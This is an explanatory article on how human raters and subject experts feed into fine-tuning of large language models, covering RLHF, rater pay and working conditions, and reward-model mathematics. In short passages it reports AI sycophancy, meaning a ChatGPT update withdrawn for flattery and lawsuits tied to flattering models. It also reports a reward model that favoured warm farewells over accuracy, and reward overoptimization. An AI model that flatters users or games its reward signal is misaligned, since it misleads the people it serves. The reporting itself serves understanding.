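# Human feedback labour in fine-tuning large language models, and the errors that automated tests miss

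## What is post-training, and where do people come into it?

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text by assigning probabilities to the possibilities. To generate text, it adds a token and predicts again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in web pages, books, code and other documents. In the lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who has built several open models, puts the usual quantity of training text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of information but continues text instead of reliably answering questions. Post-training is all the training after this first phase, and its purpose is to make the model useful and well behaved.

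"Human feedback" covers the work of four groups. Contract raters compare, grade, correct or write model answers for pay, usually through an outside firm. Subject experts do much the same work, often also on contract, but firms hire them for their professional knowledge. Expert testers are a developer's own specialists, who try a model by hand before release. Ordinary users are unpaid, and supply their prompts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a record of how they use the product.

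The line between contract raters and subject experts is blurry, because both work on specialist topics. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, advertises contract work for investment banking analysts, linguists and legal experts. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, quotes a Guardian passage about raters who correct chatbots on medicine, architecture and astrophysics. The two groups differ in why the firm hired them, but the topic of a task is a poor guide to which group did it.

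### One prompt, from base model to public release

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models continued the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, began with George W. Bush, then drifted through the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order, a deadline in gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which researchers post-trained from the same base model, stopped after two sentences, which said that Bush was president and gave the dates of his two terms.

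The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Someone writes a prompt and a good reply, in this case perhaps Bush's name and his dates in office, and training raises the probability of each token in that reply. In the early years people wrote most of these replies with great care, but other models now write many of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing a ChatGPT update, describes the example answers as "written by humans or existing models".

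Preference comparisons give the model information about what to avoid, which imitation does not. A rater reads two or more answers to one prompt and marks the best. For the 2006 prompt, one answer might give only the name and another might add the dates. Both are correct, so the rater chooses by what a reader would want. Lambert's lecture has a clearer example, a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. In one answer, the Apollo program culminates in a successful lunar landing. In the other, people build a special rocket, and two astronauts walk around and come home safely. Most adults would quickly pick the second, but writing a formula that picks it is much harder.

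Lambert points out in the online edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer is often only better than the alternatives on the screen, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong. The choice can also be made by an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares a model's answers. Lambert remarks that much of what trains reward models today is AI feedback, even though the method is named for human feedback.

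Raters cannot read every answer that a model writes during training. So developers train a second model, the reward model, on the comparisons they have already collected. It takes any prompt and answer and returns a score, which is high when the raters would probably have preferred that answer. People add nothing new at this point, since the reward model extrapolates from their earlier choices. (Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons.)

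In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, each answer gets a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the score comes from a measure learned from human judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. But the procedure works with any score, and the general term for such a score is "reward signal". For the 2006 prompt, the score could come from a few lines of code that check whether the answer contains the name Bush.

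OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. Staff choose the signals and how much weight each one gets, and these choices shape how the trained model behaves. Human judgement therefore affects training even if no rater reads any answers.

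Developers then check the model before release. An offline evaluation is an automated test of the model on a fixed set of prompts; OpenAI runs them for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, among other things. A regression test is rerun to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. If the old model correctly named Bush and the new one names somebody else, that case is a negative flip. If a question has no single correct answer, an AI judge can grade the reply against a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points. These tests run without supervision, but people decide which prompts to include and what counts as passing.

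Alongside these automated checks, expert testers at OpenAI spend significant time with each new model, looking for problems that the other tests might miss. The company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". For its most capable models and for risky new products, OpenAI also uses red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour. Once a candidate model looks good, a small number of users get it in an A/B test, which compares their behaviour with that of other users. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

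Companies continue to collect feedback after releasing a model to the public. Lambert notes that, depending on the product, a company may train later models on its users' choices or use them only to measure models. OpenAI has done both, and in an April 2025 update it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal.

### InstructGPT, the 2022 template

The standard sequence of example answers, reward model and reinforcement learning goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its base model at the time, into a family of models called InstructGPT. Earlier researchers had used the same method on narrower tasks such as summarising text.

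OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data company. Candidates first took a screening test in which they had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. They also had to write careful replies to delicate prompts.

The labellers who passed began by writing prompts, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction. They also wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine model outputs at a time. Ranking nine outputs produces 36 pairwise comparisons. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model about 33,000, and reinforcement learning about 31,000. The reinforcement learning prompts had no human labels, but customers had written all of them, along with about four-fifths of the reward model's prompts.

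The contractors then compared the models' answers. They preferred those from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

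The people grading the models had also produced the training data, which could have biased the 85% figure. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had produced none of the data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The check is useful but limited, because both groups came from the same two suppliers.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model had learned the preferences of its contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. It had also learned the preferences of the researchers, who wrote the contractors' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The instructions changed during the project, from putting helpfulness first when contractors labelled training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models.

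Anthropic, another developer, made different choices in the same year. Its researchers, quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves rather than setting out to define the words. They selected workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not filter for agreement. Anthropic's workers were closer to supplying their own standard than OpenAI's contractors in 2022, who largely applied the researchers' standard.

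### The mix by 2026

OpenAI generally told its 2022 contractors to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise to do. Tasks that need expertise have since become central to the work. According to Lambert, apart from preference comparisons, human data is now used mainly for writing prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do.

Josh Dzieza described the new work in a feature for The Verge and New York magazine, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Mercor said about 30,000 professionals worked through its platform each week.

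Subject experts also compare answers, and they follow tighter procedures than the 2022 contractors did. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare long research reports. At least three judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most InstructGPT comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, to save money.

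As well as experts, developers now rely on tasks that a program can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs tests on its code, and the result determines the reward. No reward model or human rater scores the answers. Tülu 3 named the method in 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek made it popular with its R1 model in 2025.

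The method needs a correct answer to check against, as *RubricHub* (2026) notes, and much ordinary use of a chatbot has none. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even in mathematics, a developer may also want to reward style, consistency or a certain length of answer, and must decide how much each is worth.

Rubrics are the main attempt to extend this approach to open-ended work. A financial analysis, for example, has no answer key, so a rubric lists what it should contain. An AI judge assesses the answer on each criterion, and the training procedure combines the results into one score. This method depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

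Four Chinese model families, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, use criteria of this kind in training or data preparation, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). For GLM-5's chat and role-playing data, the criteria include creativity and consistency over long dialogues. Machines also write rubrics. *ARES* (2026) describes a system that turned documents from the first phase of training into 100,000 tasks with rubrics, across ten domains.

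NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a guide to one of the company's 2026 models, describes a recipe that combines all of these methods. It starts with supervised fine-tuning and uses verifiable rewards, RLHF and training by a panel of specialised teacher models, which guide the model token by token on its own outputs. For RLHF, NVIDIA used a generative reward model, which is itself a language model. Human choices may have shaped such a reward model, but they are several steps removed from the answers it scores.

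### How little developers publish

Nobody outside the companies can say how much of this work people still do. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and reports that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He also reports that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

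That holds even though some developers publish a lot. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preferences, and NVIDIA also released Nemotron 3 Ultra with its reward model and a collection of post-training data. Rubrics are documented less consistently, and the 2026 survey found that developers often only partly describe how they use them.

The people doing the work may know no more than outsiders. In Dzieza's feature, the managers of the Mercor project referred to the developer only as "the client", and the writer Dzieza followed never learned what the data was for. Contracts also limit disclosure because, according to Lambert, their default terms often forbid the buyer to release what it made with the data.

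## What do human raters do, and on what terms?

Most raters sign contracts that forbid them to discuss their work, so much of what outsiders know comes from leaked instructions and from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. These accounts are detailed, but they cover only a few companies, and raters with a grievance may have been the most willing to talk.

### Reading real conversations for Project Lily

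In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media revealed that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contract raters to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) drew on instruction guides, users' prompts, the raters' scoring system and their workplace chat channels on Slack.

A rater picks a task from an online dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. The rater then writes a summary of what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several replies from ChatGPT. The summary matters because people often ask for things indirectly. Someone who pastes in an angry email from a landlord may want a draft reply, an explanation of the law or some sympathy, and the rater has to decide which before judging the replies.

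Under one guide, an excellent reply should "understand the user's intent, provide helpful and accurate assistance", in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Many of the more specific rules are about style. Raters look for excessive "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy, according to *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under ‘Project Lily’* (Patel, 2026), which summarises 404 Media's reporting. The rules also forbid ChatGPT from presenting itself as a person. It may write that it found some information, but not "as a chef, I like to" or "I know what that's like".

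OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update over sycophancy in 2025, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits partly blame an overly flattering model for users' suicides. But raters can find it hard to tell flattery from warmth. Praise for a user's business plan could be either, depending on how good the plan is, so the rater has to judge the plan as well as the tone. One rater told 404 Media that the job was "very rote" and that the rules kept changing and often contradicted one another.

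Raters give accuracy less attention than the guide's definition suggests. Patel reports that those on Project Lily flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy, and infers that other teams check the facts.

Raters must escalate any task that raises a possible safety concern or contains personal information. As part of its separate safety monitoring, OpenAI reviews chats when it detects that a user is planning to hurt other people.

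The dashboard hides usernames, but a "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt, outlining what the person has used ChatGPT for and possibly where they live. Some users ask ChatGPT to keep what they write to itself, so they evidently do not expect a human reader. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

OpenAI responded that it first passes conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information. On its page about the model, OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and can remove too much or too little, especially in short texts.

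404 Media also asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after the story came out, according to The Next Web's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI's policy lets a limited number of authorised staff and trusted service providers see user content for purposes that include improving its models. Users can opt out of letting the company train on their chats.

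Other developers also use human readers. Anthropic confirmed that people review chats from users who switch on the relevant setting, and said it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini chatbot displays a notice that people review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but that it lets them see some on personalisation projects, in line with its published privacy policies.

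The Next Web argues that hiding people's names does not end a company's privacy obligations in Europe. The European Union's highest court ruled in September 2025 that a company must tell people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient cannot identify them.

### An invented rating task

404 Media did not quote any of the prompts it saw, to protect its sources. The following task is invented, but a rater could work through it under rules like Project Lily's.

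A user writes: "I bought a coat on 20 January and the shop takes returns for 30 days after purchase. It's too big. What's the last day I can take it back, and can you write a short message asking to swap it for a medium?"

Reply A gives the last day as 20 February and offers this message: "Hello, I bought a coat from you on 20 January and it's too big. Could I swap it for a medium? Thank you."

Reply B opens with "Ugh, I know what that's like!" and gives the last day as 19 February. Its message begins "Dear Sir or Madam, I am writing to enquire whether it would be possible to exchange the garment which I purchased from your establishment", and continues in the same style for four more lines.

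The rater first sums up what the user wants, which is a deadline and a short message asking for an exchange. Both replies include both, so neither loses marks for leaving something out.

Reply A is clearly better on style. Its message is short and sounds like something a customer would send. Reply B claims an experience a chatbot cannot have had, which the rules forbid, and its message is stiff and much too long.

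But Reply A has the wrong date. January has 31 days, so the thirtieth day after 20 January is 19 February. The mistake is easy to overlook because 20 February is one month later, and people tend to treat 30 days as a month. A user who trusted Reply A could reach the shop a day too late.

A careful rater would notice that the two dates differ and open a calendar. If both replies had given 20 February, nothing on the screen would have prompted a check.

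The rater's choice depends on the instructions. A rater who puts accuracy first will choose Reply B, because the user can easily delete a silly opening line but may not discover the wrong date in time. A rater told to flag only obvious mistakes may well choose Reply A, and a bare preference for Reply A would not record the error. A written critique records more of the rater's judgement. It could say that Reply B has the right date but should drop its first sentence and use a simpler message.

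### Writing questions, answers and criteria for Mercor

Other raters, many of them subject experts, write the material themselves. The most detailed account is Josh Dzieza's feature on Mercor, *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom used false names because they feared retaliation.

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment service that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. It later changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals who could produce training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers, and investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in 2025.

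One of the workers, whom Dzieza calls Katya, was a freelance journalist who moved into content marketing and then lost that work to ChatGPT. An AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her about her CV. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined the large question-and-rubric project described earlier, where each task took hours and other workers then reviewed the result.

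Companies divide this work into several jobs. Some people write rubrics, and others grade them. Some use a finished rubric to judge a chatbot's answers, while others use it to write a "golden output", the ideal answer. Still others write a "reasoning trace", which explains each step towards the golden output in the style of a chatbot thinking to itself.

Developers sometimes want rubrics only for questions that their models cannot yet answer. Workers must then write "stumpers", requests that make a model fail. One retail specialist tried asking models to build a dashboard for managing stock, but found stumping them much harder than it sounded. Models fail in unexpected places. Dzieza describes how a model may solve advanced physics problems yet tell a traveller to change between two railway lines that never meet. Finding such a weakness takes time, imagination and enough knowledge to recognise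 the failure.

The most elaborate projects simulate an entire workplace, which Mercor calls "world-building". Mercor assembles a team of lawyers, teachers, consultants, bankers or human resources managers and gives them their own email accounts, calendars and chat software. The team then acts out its profession and produces a hundred or more files about one piece of business, in one case a fictional mining company's decision about whether to move into data centres. A worker recalled spending 16 hours a day on such files for several days in a row. A second team used the first team's presentations, minutes and forecasts to set tasks that a model working inside the simulated company would fail, and then wrote new rubrics and golden outputs for those tasks.

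OpenAI has also asked contractors for real work files, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. In a project OpenAI ran with Handshake AI, another supplier of training data, contractors had to submit documents, spreadsheets, presentations or code, each with the original request, such as a manager's instruction. OpenAI preferred complex work that had taken a long time. It told contractors to remove personal and confidential details before uploading, and suggested a ChatGPT-based tool to help. Contractors therefore had to decide for themselves what counted as confidential to a current or former employer.

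Mercor also offers simpler work. In Katya's second project, which was closer to Project Lily, she assessed conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She looked at how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Elsewhere in the industry, an aspiring screenwriter recorded himself asking a chatbot for a fitness plan while he rattled pots and pans. A former online tutor listened to one-minute conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each speaker started and stopped.

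Some people do comparable work directly for the developers. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Khaleda Khan describes six months at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Khan corrected Grok's transcripts of speakers with different accents, helped train it in Hindi and Urdu, and flagged unnatural phrasing. She also traced how Grok reached its answers about politics, crime and other news, and corrected it when it made up facts. Breaking news was especially difficult. Her work was more like newspaper fact-checking than choosing the better of two replies.

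### Rating Google's AI answers through GlobalLogic

Google buys much of its rating work from GlobalLogic, owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. The Guardian and WIRED reported on this work in September 2025, and Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes their articles at length. According to the Guardian, thousands of GlobalLogic workers rate and moderate the output of Gemini and of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with search results.

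Some of GlobalLogic's raters, called "super raters", must have a master's degree or a doctorate. Many are writers, teachers or people from creative fields. The company often hires them for specialist knowledge, so they count as subject experts, though a doctorate in one field does not qualify someone to check answers in another.

Ten of these workers told the Guardian that they had grown disillusioned. They said they worked in isolation under ever tighter deadlines, and felt they were helping to release a product that was unsafe for users. In May 2023, a worker for another contractor, Appen, made a similar complaint to the US Congress, arguing that the pace of the job would make Bard, Gemini's predecessor, "faulty" and "dangerous". Ten people out of thousands cannot show how common these views are, and none of these accounts includes a count of errors missed through haste.

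WIRED also saw internal documents which suggested that GlobalLogic was using its raters' judgements to train a system that could rate answers automatically.

### Reviewers who check other raters

At Handshake, contractors' rating work goes through two reviews, one by a specialist in the field, before OpenAI carries out a third. Some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that 404 Media obtained (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*).

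Another of those documents contains instructions for reviewers, whose duties include catching raters who submit work written by a chatbot. Raters can be fired for this, but some do it anyway. Reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other AI-writing detector, because these programs are unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and tasks finished suspiciously fast, and they must judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. People post examples in Slack channels and ask colleagues whether AI wrote them, and one contractor said the answer was usually yes.

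Reviewers must also keep their reasons to themselves, because a rater who knew the signs could hide them. This makes cheating harder, but an honest rater with a repetitive style would not know what to rebut. Cox does not report how often reviewers are wrong.

Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, defended the strictness. A spokesperson said the company hires experts for their "expertise and judgement", that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. The company has a commercial interest in enforcing the rule, because its customers are paying for human judgement and could get a chatbot's answer far more cheaply.

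### Who does the work, and what it pays

Suppliers advertise their workers' credentials. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Surge AI, a competitor, lists lawyers who have argued before the US Supreme Court and musicians with gold records. Recent job advertisements have been for chefs, archivists, private detectives, police lieutenants and an expert in the humour of North American teenagers.

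The raters whom journalists have interviewed often took the work because they could not find enough other work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and full-time employees who take a second job in the evenings. The weak job market has helped the suppliers recruit. In August 2025 Handshake, which also runs a job site for people early in their careers, found that job postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per job had risen by 26%.

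Pay varies widely. At the low end, Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT's AI content filters devastated workers' mental health* covers a TIME investigation of Sama, an outsourcing firm whose employees labelled disturbing text so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. They worked through 150 to 250 passages a day, and some described the job as torture. The high end is the figure in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

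The main survey of American workers is Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The Alphabet Workers Union, its branch for staff and contractors at Google's parent company, carried out the study with TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15. Both organisations campaign for better conditions, and the sample is small for such a large workforce. The survey covers data work in general, including rating search results, so its figures do not describe chatbot rating alone.

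| Work | Reported hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling disturbing text for a ChatGPT filter | $1.32 to $2 | Popular Science, from TIME |
| Data work in the United States | $15 (median) | Communications Workers of America |
| Copywriting, in the advertisement that Katya answered | from $45 | 凤凰网 |
| Project Lily | more than $50 | Patel, from 404 Media |
| Specialist work for AI developers | up to $150 and beyond | Bianet |
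| Highest reported rate | $1,000 | Advisor Perspectives |

Hourly rates are a poor guide to income because the hours are so uncertain. Moneywise, citing Bloomberg, reports that Mercor pays its contractors more than $2 million a day in total. Mercor reports about 30,000 professionals a week. If both figures describe the same period, the average is about $470 a week per person, or roughly ten hours of work at $45 an hour.

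Respondents to the union's survey worked a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year at $15 an hour. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

Two of the four journalists in the Reuters Institute article, Khan and a data labeller at Meta, earned more from the work than they could in journalism, and the labeller used the steady income to keep freelancing. The other two usually earned less than in journalism. One was paid by the task and had to compete for assignments, and the other worked by the hour for a German start-up.

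### Unpaid hours and shrinking time limits

Raters often have to wait for work. In the union's survey, 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone who earned $15 an hour for 29 hours and waited eight more without pay would in effect earn less than $12 an hour.

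Katya's second Mercor project worked similarly. Managers announced on Slack that new tasks would arrive in half an hour. Everyone dropped what they were doing and raced through the tasks until none remained, like piranhas, as she put it. Then they politely asked for more on Slack, mentioning their rent or a child's birthday. Katya began to leave the dinner table whenever she heard a notification.

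Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed at Mercor said that as a project went on, the requirements grew, the time limits shrank and the pay fell. Katya's third project closely resembled her first, except that she also had to make the model fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. For the retail specialist with the stock dashboard, the time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half.

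Software called Insightful enforces these limits. It monitors everything workers do on their computers and times them to the second. If it classifies time as unproductive, Mercor may deduct that time from their pay. If they stop typing for a few minutes, it displays a question about whether they have been working. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris saw colleagues mention on Slack that a difficult task had taken longer than the limit, and noticed the next day that they were gone. He started switching Insightful off while he read instructions, to look faster, and kept working unpaid after he reached the limit. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI.

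Unrecorded hours also mislead managers. If Chris spends five hours on a task and the software records three and a half, the shorter limit seems realistic, and managers have no reason to relax it.

The union found similar pressure elsewhere. Many employers set an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the respondents who worked to such estimates felt they were often too short for accurate work. Also, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Communications Workers of America argues that these conditions make AI systems riskier. The survey did not measure raters' mistakes, but the argument is plausible because many errors resemble the date in the invented example, which a rater finds only by stopping to count.

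### Secrecy, sudden endings and labour disputes

Mercor's projects have code names, and if workers find out who the client is, their contracts forbid them to tell anyone, including colleagues. Under one Mercor agreement, they may say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Workers are so afraid of breaking these rules that on public forums they replace the code names with invented ones, such as "Poe" for a project named Raven.

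Secrecy protects a developer's plans but deprives raters of useful information. The same reply could be good in an app for children and poor in a tool for lawyers. A rater who does not know what the data is for must guess or apply the written criteria mechanically.

Projects can end without warning. Katya's first one stopped two days after she started, and a manager announced several days later that the client had cancelled it. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. When Mercor next offered her work, on a Sunday evening, she had 45 minutes between signing the contract and the first training call. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, heard for five weeks that a project was about to resume. When it did, she had more to do in less time. In Longreads, which recommends Dzieza's feature, a screenwriter calls the work "the gig economy to the very extreme". Working directly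 for a developer can be just as insecure. xAI did not renew Khan's contract after her six months.

Mercor can stop and start projects this easily because its workers are independent contractors. But under US law, a company has limited power to dictate when and how its contractors work. Some people therefore accuse the AI training companies of misclassifying employees as contractors, and Moneywise reports that cases on this are still open. Software that times people to the second and prompts them to explain why they have stopped typing seems likely to come up in these disputes.

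The dispute at GlobalLogic is mostly about organising. Some of Google's raters tried to form a union in 2025 and say that the effort was quashed. In July, GlobalLogic ordered its workers in Austin, Texas, back to the office. In September, WIRED reported that more than 200 contractors had lost their jobs while the company continued to hire others. Two workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to organise. One alleged that GlobalLogic had fired him for bringing up pay transparency, and the other for speaking up for himself and his colleagues.

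Google replied that the raters work for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Their contracts are with those companies, but the reply did not address their complaint that tight deadlines were making Google's products less safe.

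## How does a rater's judgement change the model?

When a rater marks one reply as better than another, the software stores the prompt, the winning reply and the losing reply. It records how much better the winner was, or why, only if the rater also fills in a grade or a critique. The chatbot does not change until a developer collects thousands of these records, fits a reward model to them, and uses the reward model's scores to train the chatbot.

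### Turning choices into scores

The usual way to get scores out of choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

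Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, or rewards, of two answers to the same prompt, and $e$ is about 2.718. The logistic function, $\sigma$, turns any number $z$ into a probability. If the two scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to choose either answer. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of being chosen if the gap is 1, and a 95% chance if the gap is 3.

The formula also gives the gap from the raters' choices. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer A, the odds in favour of A are 7 to 3, and the gap that fits is the natural logarithm of those odds, $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85.

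The reward model's predictions depend only on the gap between two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so a reward of 2 is neither good nor bad in itself. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

Real preferences do not fit this picture very well. According to *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular when the choice is complex. Preferences also have many dimensions, which the method reduces to one number. A 70 to 30 split could come from 100 people who all waver, or from 70 who always want A and 30 who always want B. The fitted gap is 0.85 either way, although in the second case the developer has two groups of users who want different things.

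### Training the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues made their reward model from a copy of a model trained with supervised fine-tuning. They removed the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, and trained the model to output a single number instead. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the chatbot had 175 billion, because a larger one took more computation to run and could be unstable during training.

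Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The letter $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $x$ for a prompt, $y_w$ for the answer that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. The reward model gives answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the stored comparisons, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Everything after $\log$ is the probability the reward model currently gives to the rater's choice. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

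Suppose the reward model starts by giving A and B the same score. Each of the 100 comparisons then pushes on the gap between the scores, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the option the rater rejected. At first that probability is 0.5 in every comparison. The 70 raters who chose A push the gap up with a total strength of 35, and the 30 who chose B push it down with a total of 15, so the gap widens. When it reaches 0.85, the pushes are 70 × 0.3 and 30 × 0.7. Both equal 21, so the gap stops changing.

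One rater's choice makes a small difference here. If that rater had chosen B instead of A, the split would have been 69 to 31 and the gap 0.80.

### Extending the judgements to new prompts

All the scores come from the same parameters, so training on a comparison of two replies about returning a coat also shifts the scores of replies about train tickets and job applications. If raters choose short, natural messages over stiff ones on hundreds of different prompts, the easiest way for training to reduce the loss is to raise the score of such messages in general. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning could therefore use prompts that no labeller had judged.

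However, a comparison does not show which feature of an answer the rater liked. In the invented coat example, Reply A had the better style but the wrong date. A rater who picked it for its style would also have slightly raised the score of the wrong date. Other comparisons can correct this, as long as the style and the mistake do not keep appearing together.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an accidental feature of this kind that Meta found in a reward model trained on the behaviour of ordinary users. People using the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart, called a Love reaction, on a reply. Meta trained the model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to estimate how likely a reply was to get one. Users often gave hearts as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.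 The reward model gave high scores to warm language and farewells. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals.

The reward model still did very well on one important test. Meta used it to score ten versions of its chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with how often users gave hearts in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions to score well on this reward model, so the test could not show what would happen if it did.

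More comparisons generally make a reward model better at new prompts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons gave no improvement over training once.

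### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for moving away

With the reward model finished, the developer freezes it and trains the chatbot to score well. The standard aim has two parts:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta$ is its set of parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with $y$. The first part is the average reward of the model's answers. In the second part, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the starting model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers written by the model in training, and it is zero if the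 two models are identical. The developer chooses the penalty coefficient $\beta$, which is positive, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the starting model.

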